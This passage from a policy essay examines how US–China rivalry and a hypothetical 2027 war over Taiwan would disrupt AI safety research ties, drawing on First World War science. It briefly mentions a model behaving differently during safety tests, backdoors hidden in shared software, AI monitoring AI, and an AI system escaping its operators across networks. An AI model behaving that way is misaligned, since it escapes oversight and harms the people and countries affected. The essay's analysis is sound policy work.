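American agencies have meanwhile tightened their rules on joint research. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, used to decide case by case whether its grant holders could work with certain foreign institutions. According to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026), it moved in July 2026 to a full ban that also covers the institutions' employees. Like the wartime laws on trading with the enemy, the ban depends on where a person works. An American professor may therefore have to drop a Chinese co-author whose research has nothing to do with weapons.

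The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers security risks, known as the 1286 list after a section of a 2018 defence law. On 19 October 2026 it announced that several American universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with institutions on the list, which probably meant ending most of them. Four days later, China's commerce ministry protested and threatened to take unspecified "necessary steps" (People's Daily Online, *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*, 2026).

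The case for such reviews is that some Chinese universities do work for the military, and a visiting researcher can take home methods as well as papers. This concern also applies to safety research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product or weapon. The case against is that a list of institutions covers everyone who works at them, whether or not they do military work, and that a government would often want its rival to have safety findings.

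Travel is difficult in both directions. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they had ties to institutions that helped the Chinese military acquire civilian technology. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

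Perhaps for this reason, most of the meetings in 2026 were held outside the United States. A researcher from Beijing could go to London, Singapore, Seoul, Paris or Sydney without an American visa. However, all of the host countries except Singapore are formal allies of the United States.

### Access to models

Researchers usually study the most advanced American models over the internet, while the models run on the developer's computers. The developer or its government can end that access at any time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government was worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. They were available again on 1 July.

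OpenAI had a milder experience in the same weeks. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials had time to assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July. An October article in *Lawfare* on what it called a de facto licensing system describes both cases. The government had announced a voluntary framework for testing new models, but a company that can lose its best products overnight has good reason to treat the government's requests as mandatory.

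Anyone who was running an experiment on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on 12 June presumably had to stop for 19 days. The delay was short by the standards of the First World War, but the United States was not at war with anyone whose access it wanted to cut, and its officials needed no new law. Chinese researchers had less to lose, because American companies had already shut most of them out. Anthropic, for example, announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were.

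An open-weight model is much harder to withdraw. The Chinese government could forbid Alibaba to release its next one, but it could not delete the copies already in American laboratories. This also worries many safety researchers. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it afterwards. The models most likely to remain available during a political dispute are therefore also the ones that governments have the strongest safety reasons to restrict.

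Secrecy inside the companies also limits cooperation, between colleagues in the same city as much as between those in rival countries. The same authors report that developers increasingly use AI systems internally to supervise other AI systems. Outsiders cannot check how well this works without a company's permission, so the authors ask for secure access for independent evaluators. They concede that sensitive intellectual property will stay out of any exchange.

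Evaluators also withhold information, sometimes for good reasons. Canada's safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold test questions on biological or nuclear weapons and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. A Chinese institute would need that withheld material to repeat such a test.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration about advanced AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to developing a common framework for evaluating models, publishing non-sensitive findings, and warning one another of serious incidents. The developers among them also promised to be able to shut down their models, even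 during training.

Governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who signed on the day of the declaration and says that others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) appeared a day later.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Changes in the Dutch list, 10 November |
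|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | Leaves out Sakana AI |
| Other organisations | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Names none |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. No Chinese company is on either list. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and it sets no common limit on how much risk a developer may take.

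The signatories also didn't quite agree on a text. The French and Dutch versions call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version leaves out verification. The difference may be only a late edit, but verification is what rivals need most, since neither would take the other's word. For now, the Paris Call mainly connects American companies with governments friendly to the United States, which already had plenty of ways to talk to them.

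### Governments, companies and individuals

No standing arrangement in the table below has both the American and the Chinese government as an official participant.

| Tie | Rests mainly on | Official part of the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments, above all Britain's | China nominated an expert, the United States did not |
| Network of government institutes | Governments | The United States is a member, China is not |
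| Paris Call | Governments and companies | Neither signed |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Individuals, with Singapore's government as host | None |
| IDAIS | Individuals | None |
| NeurIPS | Individuals and sponsoring companies, under American law | None |
| Preprints | Individuals | None |
| Open-weight models | The companies that release them | None |

Direct contact between Americans and Chinese therefore depends mostly on people who attend dialogues as individuals and on companies that publish for commercial reasons. One advantage is that Yao and Russell could sign a statement together without anyone first settling whether the two governments recognised each other's institutes. Another is that no council can expel a country, because the dialogues have no member countries. But an individual needs an employer's permission, a visa and often a grant, and a government can influence all three.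 A company that gives away its best model this year may also sell the next one.

Three of the main ties also involve the same four people. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang founded IDAIS, sit on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, and worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio as chair and the others as senior advisers. Yao and Zhang, the two from China, work at the same university.

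## What a great-power war would do to AI safety research ties

The Cold War is weak evidence of what a great-power war would do to AI safety research ties, because the American-Soviet rivalry never became open war. Yet writers who want American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on AI safety usually take their precedents from it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the IDAIS meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 on. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint institute modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where American and Soviet scientists worked together.

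The years 1914–1926 are better evidence, though hardly anyone seems to have applied them to AI safety. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and president-elect of the International Science Council, unintentionally comes close in *The fight to keep science global* (APS News, 2026). He quotes an 1899 *Nature* article saying that science "can assert itself even when the political atmosphere is not unclouded", and finds these words truer than ever. The article marked the founding of his council's predecessor, evidently the International Association of Academies (IAA), whose work the war stopped fifteen years later.

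### Five steps of the rupture

The last column of the table is a judgement about how hard each step would hit AI safety researchers.

| Step | 1914–1926 | Present counterpart | Compared with 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of loyalty | Manifesto of the 93 and the replies | Statements by official scientific bodies | Faster, but easier to discount |
| Recruitment into war work | Gas, explosives, submarine detection | Government plans to call on AI experts | Stronger |
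| Cut channels | Cables, letters, journals | Access to models and peer review | Weaker for papers, stronger for models |
| Loss of a shared host | IAA left in Berlin | Offices in Britain and California | About the same |
| Exclusion after the war | The IRC's exclusion rule | Funding bans and sanctions lists | Harder to impose everywhere, harder to lift |

Scientific bodies already make political statements in peacetime. In the NeurIPS dispute of March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference's host of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. In a war, organisers on either side could collect thousands of signatures in a day. Foreign colleagues would probably take these less seriously than the manifesto, because they know how hard it is for a scientist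 in China to refuse. The greater risk comes from a few individuals. So many of the ties depend on Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell that the dialogues could end if any one of them signed a text defending an attack on civilians. The signature might also be fake. Gaston Darboux asked in 1915 how his academy could know who had really signed, and today anyone can forge a video of a scientist endorsing a war.

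Recruiting AI safety researchers for a war would be easier than recruiting scientists was in 1914. German scientists then often took the initiative before generals and politicians did, according to 1914-1918-online's *Science and Technology (Germany)*. This time the American government has moved first. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes plans for a "Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the memorandum also tells federal agencies to prioritize research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That is close to a description of AI safety research, so many safety researchers would not have to change subject to help the army, as a botanist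 did in 1914.

Their employers would have little room to object. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China's government would be unlikely to ask less of its own companies.

Losing a shared host would do about as much damage as it did in 1914. The *International AI Safety Report* has its secretariat in London and NeurIPS has its foundation in California, so in a US–China war both would probably be on the same side. But each government already has its own international grouping to fall back on, which the academies of 1914 did not. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American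 initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Neither grouping is a research body, but either could sponsor one quickly, whereas the Allied academies took almost five years to found theirs.

Exclusion might begin before a war did. A proposed White House rule would bar federal grant money from bilateral projects with China, extending to all federally funded science a restriction that has applied to NASA since 2011. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of *Washington Post* reporting in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Many American scientists have objected. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, counts nearly 500,000 public comments, and the *Post* found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 were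 negative. But scientists could not repeal such a rule themselves, whereas the IRC's members eventually repealed theirs.

China would also be harder to isolate than Germany was. According to The Wire China, 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York society, published in 2025 had a corresponding author in China. Germany had sent a similar share, 42%, of the slips in the scientific catalogue by 1905. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Chinese government also has the money to build its own international system, which German scientists lacked in 1919, so an attempt to exclude China would more likely produce two separate research communities than one isolated country.

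### A war over Taiwan

Suppose the United States and China go to war over Taiwan in October 2027, neither uses nuclear weapons, and the fighting ends two years later without a clear winner. When the war starts, a new edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is in draft, and NeurIPS has already chosen its papers for December. A researcher in Boston and another in Shanghai are halfway through a joint study of whether an open-weight model behaves differently during safety tests. Nobody could predict the course of such a war, but what happened to scientific ties in 1914 and 2022 gives some idea of what would happen to these three.

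Institutions would act in the first week. *The conduct of science in times of war* (Hudson, Harayama et al., 2022) records that the German government recommended freezing academic ties with Russia on the day of the invasion of Ukraine. The European Commission stopped payments to Russian institutions six days later. The US government did not announce its policy on research ties until 10 June, but it was not fighting Russia, and it would be unlikely to wait three months in a war of its own.

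If Britain sided with the United States, the report's secretariat would probably stop sending drafts to China's nominee within days. Yao and Zhang might ask the editors to remove their names for their own safety. The American government would have less to withdraw because, according to the commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, it declined to back the 2026 edition.

Wartime sanctions would restrict whose papers NeurIPS could legally publish. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, American law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, and the foundation may not provide them to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. The foundation also turns away people it reasonably believes have ties to someone on the list. If Washington listed Tsinghua and Peking universities, the organisers would have to drop papers already accepted from them, probably including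 some with American co-authors.

University lawyers would tell the researcher in Boston to stop writing to the collaborator in Shanghai. The two would lose their shared folder, but each would still have a copy of the model and of the data so far.

In the first year of the war, the report's editors would have to decide whether to publish without the Chinese advisers or wait. They would probably publish, and many readers in Beijing would treat the report as enemy propaganda. The UN's scientific panel would be the obvious substitute, because its 40 members come from every UN region. But its mandate lasts only three years, as Tanner and colleagues point out, so it would probably run out before the fighting ended, and governments at war with each other would have to negotiate its renewal.

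NeurIPS would meet without anyone from mainland China, and Chinese researchers would present their work at home. Chinese scientific bodies have begun to prepare for this. After the March 2026 dispute, they asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive, according to The Wire China.

The researcher in Boston might by now be testing military systems and publishing nothing. The one in Shanghai might post half the study as a preprint, without naming the American. Colleagues in Boston could read it the next day, but they could not ask directly why one experiment had failed. They would need a friend in Singapore or Zurich to pass on their questions, much as Willem de Sitter connected Einstein with Eddington.

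After the ceasefire, neither side could dictate terms as the Allied academies did in 1919. The report would be the easiest of the three ties to restore, because it needs only a few dozen senior people who want to agree on the facts, and some of them would remember working together. For NeurIPS, Washington would first have to take the universities off its list, and then Chinese researchers would have to want to come back, which is far from certain. The China Association for Science and Technology kept refusing to recognise papers from the 2026 conference even after the organisers apologised. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The German academies also stayed away after the IRC repealed its rule.

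Two co-authors on opposite sides of the war could write to each other within weeks of the ceasefire, if they still wanted to. Their students would be worse off, because they would have started their careers without meeting anyone from the other country, and grant rules might still forbid them to work together.

### Open papers and closed models

Published results would cross borders much more easily than they did in the First World War. A government could stop them only by keeping its researchers from reading foreign preprints, which anyone in a neutral country could copy and send on.

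AI safety researchers also have fewer ties to lose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China has been the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, but most American work on the subject has no foreign co-author. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that joint work between the two countries in AI as a whole peaked in 2019. The war of 1914 broke scientific ties that were near their peak, whereas ties between American and Chinese AI researchers have been weakening for years. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people already worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

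But an AI safety paper is less useful to readers without access to the system it describes. A German chemist's article of 1916 usually explained how to repeat the work, and a reader with a decent laboratory could do so. An outsider can hardly check a paper on the safeguards of a leading American model without access to the model, and few others could build such a model. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite.

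AI safety researchers would find it harder to trust an enemy's work than chemists did, because chemists could test an enemy's recipe at the bench. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software and exploit it later. In a war, researchers would have to suspect every new tool and model from the other side.

Delays would also do more harm, because AI changes faster than chemistry did. The UN panel estimates that the amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a delay of 500 days, like the one that held up a German chemistry journal in 1917, would span two to four doublings, and a war as long as the First World War would span seven to thirteen. A safety test designed for the models of 2027 might be useless by 2031, whereas a chemist in 1919 could still use most of what he knew in 1914.

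A great-power war would probably do less damage to AI safety research that anyone can publish and repeat, such as theory and work on small models, than the First World War did to science. It would do at least as much damage to research on the most advanced systems, where rivals share little even in peacetime.

### Why the old estimates give no figure for AI safety

Iaria and colleagues estimated that American biochemists lost a third of their output, or 0.15 papers a year. That estimate rests on a gap of only about 6 percentage points between biochemists' and biologists' reliance on enemy research, so it doesn't justify expecting AI safety researchers to lose a third of theirs.

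Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese safety researchers relied on the best American work 30 points more than some comparison group did. The study's formula would predict a loss five times as large, or 0.75 papers a year. That loss is impossible because it exceeds a biochemist's entire output of about 0.45 papers a year, so the formula can't be used for a field that might depend so heavily on one country.

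After 1914, scientists suffered mostly from not knowing about the other side's new work. In a war today, safety researchers would usually know about the enemy's published work but could not use the enemy's models or talk to the people who built them. We cannot estimate from the 1914 data how much harm that would do.

Papers are also a poor measure of AI safety research. Many safety researchers work for companies, and some of their most useful results go straight into a product. If a war moved them into secret projects, they might publish far less while making military systems more reliable. But the people who had depended most on the other side's best work lost the most, and that finding probably does carry over.

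### The case for some separation

Few people would now blame Paul Langevin for keeping his submarine research from German colleagues during the First World War. Even Hudson and colleagues, who want science to stay as open as possible, accept that researchers must not aid an enemy in wartime.

Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers in joint safety research between rivals. It can advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets, and give a partner the chance to sabotage the work. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and which made models both safer and more useful. Researchers studying how AI might attack a power grid would need to know the grid's weaknesses, which no government at war would disclose.

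An essay in Lawfare calls an AI race misguided but grants that the loser could face annihilation if war broke out. Generals on both sides would therefore want to keep secret any safety method that made their weapons more reliable.

But some of an enemy's failures would harm both sides. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans benefited if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that escapes its operators in one country and spreads through networks in the other, although the two countries would find it harder to act on that reasoning while fighting each other.

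The best course is to decide by subject which ties to keep. Joint tests of AI systems' cyberattack or biological abilities should stop when a war starts, and so should shared computing. Published theory, common definitions and warnings about accidents should continue. In peacetime, Bucknall and colleagues consider both agreed protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. War would rule out inspections until a ceasefire, when both sides would need them most, because an inspector who verifies how much computing a data centre does may also learn how its owners guard it. Researchers could still develop the verification methods in the meantime.

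### Measures that might keep ties alive

Several authors hope that neutral hosts can keep scientists working together. Dijkgraaf argues that international scientific bodies can bring together researchers even from hostile nations. He cites CERN and SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan where Israelis work alongside Palestinians. Others want a host to stay out of military work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) cites CERN's founding convention of 1954, which keeps the laboratory out of research for military requirements. But the governments on CERN's council still decided to end its cooperation with Russia.

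A host for AI safety researchers would therefore need to be independent of both sides and their close allies. Singapore and Switzerland are the most plausible places, though Washington and Beijing would put pressure on both. Arranging a host before a war matters more than which city is chosen. In 1914 Berlin offered the IAA to Amsterdam only after the war had begun, and France would not agree. The editors of the *International AI Safety Report* could arrange now for its secretariat to move if a war broke out. The joint institute that The National Interest proposes would be harder to save. Elis Strömgren in Copenhagen needed little more than a telegraph office and the astronomers' trust, whereas the institute would depend on money from both governments and probably on their companies' models.

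His bureau, like the stations that tracked the earth's pole, had a small and well-defined task. The nearest equivalent for AI is the channel for AI-related incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials will run both, but researchers could agree in advance what an incident message should contain: the kind of system, what it did, how to recognise it and what stopped it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident as a first step. A fixed format would also leave less room for hidden messages, which British officials feared when astronomers sent coded telegrams to Denmark.

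This is the most promising of the measures, because each side would benefit even if it trusted the other in nothing else. It would still miss some of the worst cases, since an army would be unlikely to report a fault in a weapon it was using. According to the White House, the American memorandum also directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, any AI system the armed forces depend on, so a developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to ask the Pentagon before fixing it.

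Restraint in political statements would cost less money, but scientific organisations might find it harder on their pride. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists who work together directly can make discussions of AI safety less political. That is unlikely if their organisations issue declarations about the war. Dijkgraaf wants scientists to "push back" forcefully in defence of international work. An organisation could do this and still leave judgements about the war to its members, as the Prussian Academy tried to do in 1914. But a colleague in Taipei might take silence for indifference, and Chinese bodies could hardly stay silent if their government told them to speak. A more modest rule would be to sign nothing about events one cannot check, which the men who vouched for the German army's conduct in Louvain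 could have followed without giving up their patriotism.

Most of Europe sanctioned Russian institutions but spared individuals. Hudson and colleagues admit that this policy has a weakness, because one Western expert on autonomous vehicles could help the Russian army as much as a formal agreement could. Another problem for AI safety is that a ban on an institution may also cover its employees, as the National Science Foundation's does, so listing Tsinghua alone could shut out both Yao and Zhang. The policy would spare more people if funders and conferences let researchers at listed institutions take part in their own names, as the mechanics congress at Delft did in 1924.

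Exclusions also need an end date. Six months after the invasion of Ukraine, Kieron Flanagan, a professor of science policy at Manchester, asked what the exit strategy was for scientific isolation. One reader whom Hudson and colleagues surveyed wanted sanctions to have time limits and regular reviews. The IRC's exclusion rule instead stayed in force unless members voted to end it. In the earlier example with ten countries, France, Italy and Belgium could therefore keep the rule with 12 of 29 votes. If the rule had lapsed every two years unless two-thirds voted to renew it, they would have needed 20. Readmission should not depend on an apology, because demands for retractions, first from the Allies and then from the Germans, helped keep the two sides apart.

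Hudson and colleagues would like governments, including those of Russia and China, to agree on such rules before the next war, though they concede that this would take years. They also hope that knowing the scientific penalties in advance would help a little to deter aggression, but such penalties seem unlikely to influence a government prepared to fight over Taiwan. AI safety researchers do not need to wait for a global agreement, but they have no central council that could adopt an end date for all of them. Each conference, journal and funder would have to set its own, and none could readmit anyone while its government's sanctions forbade it.
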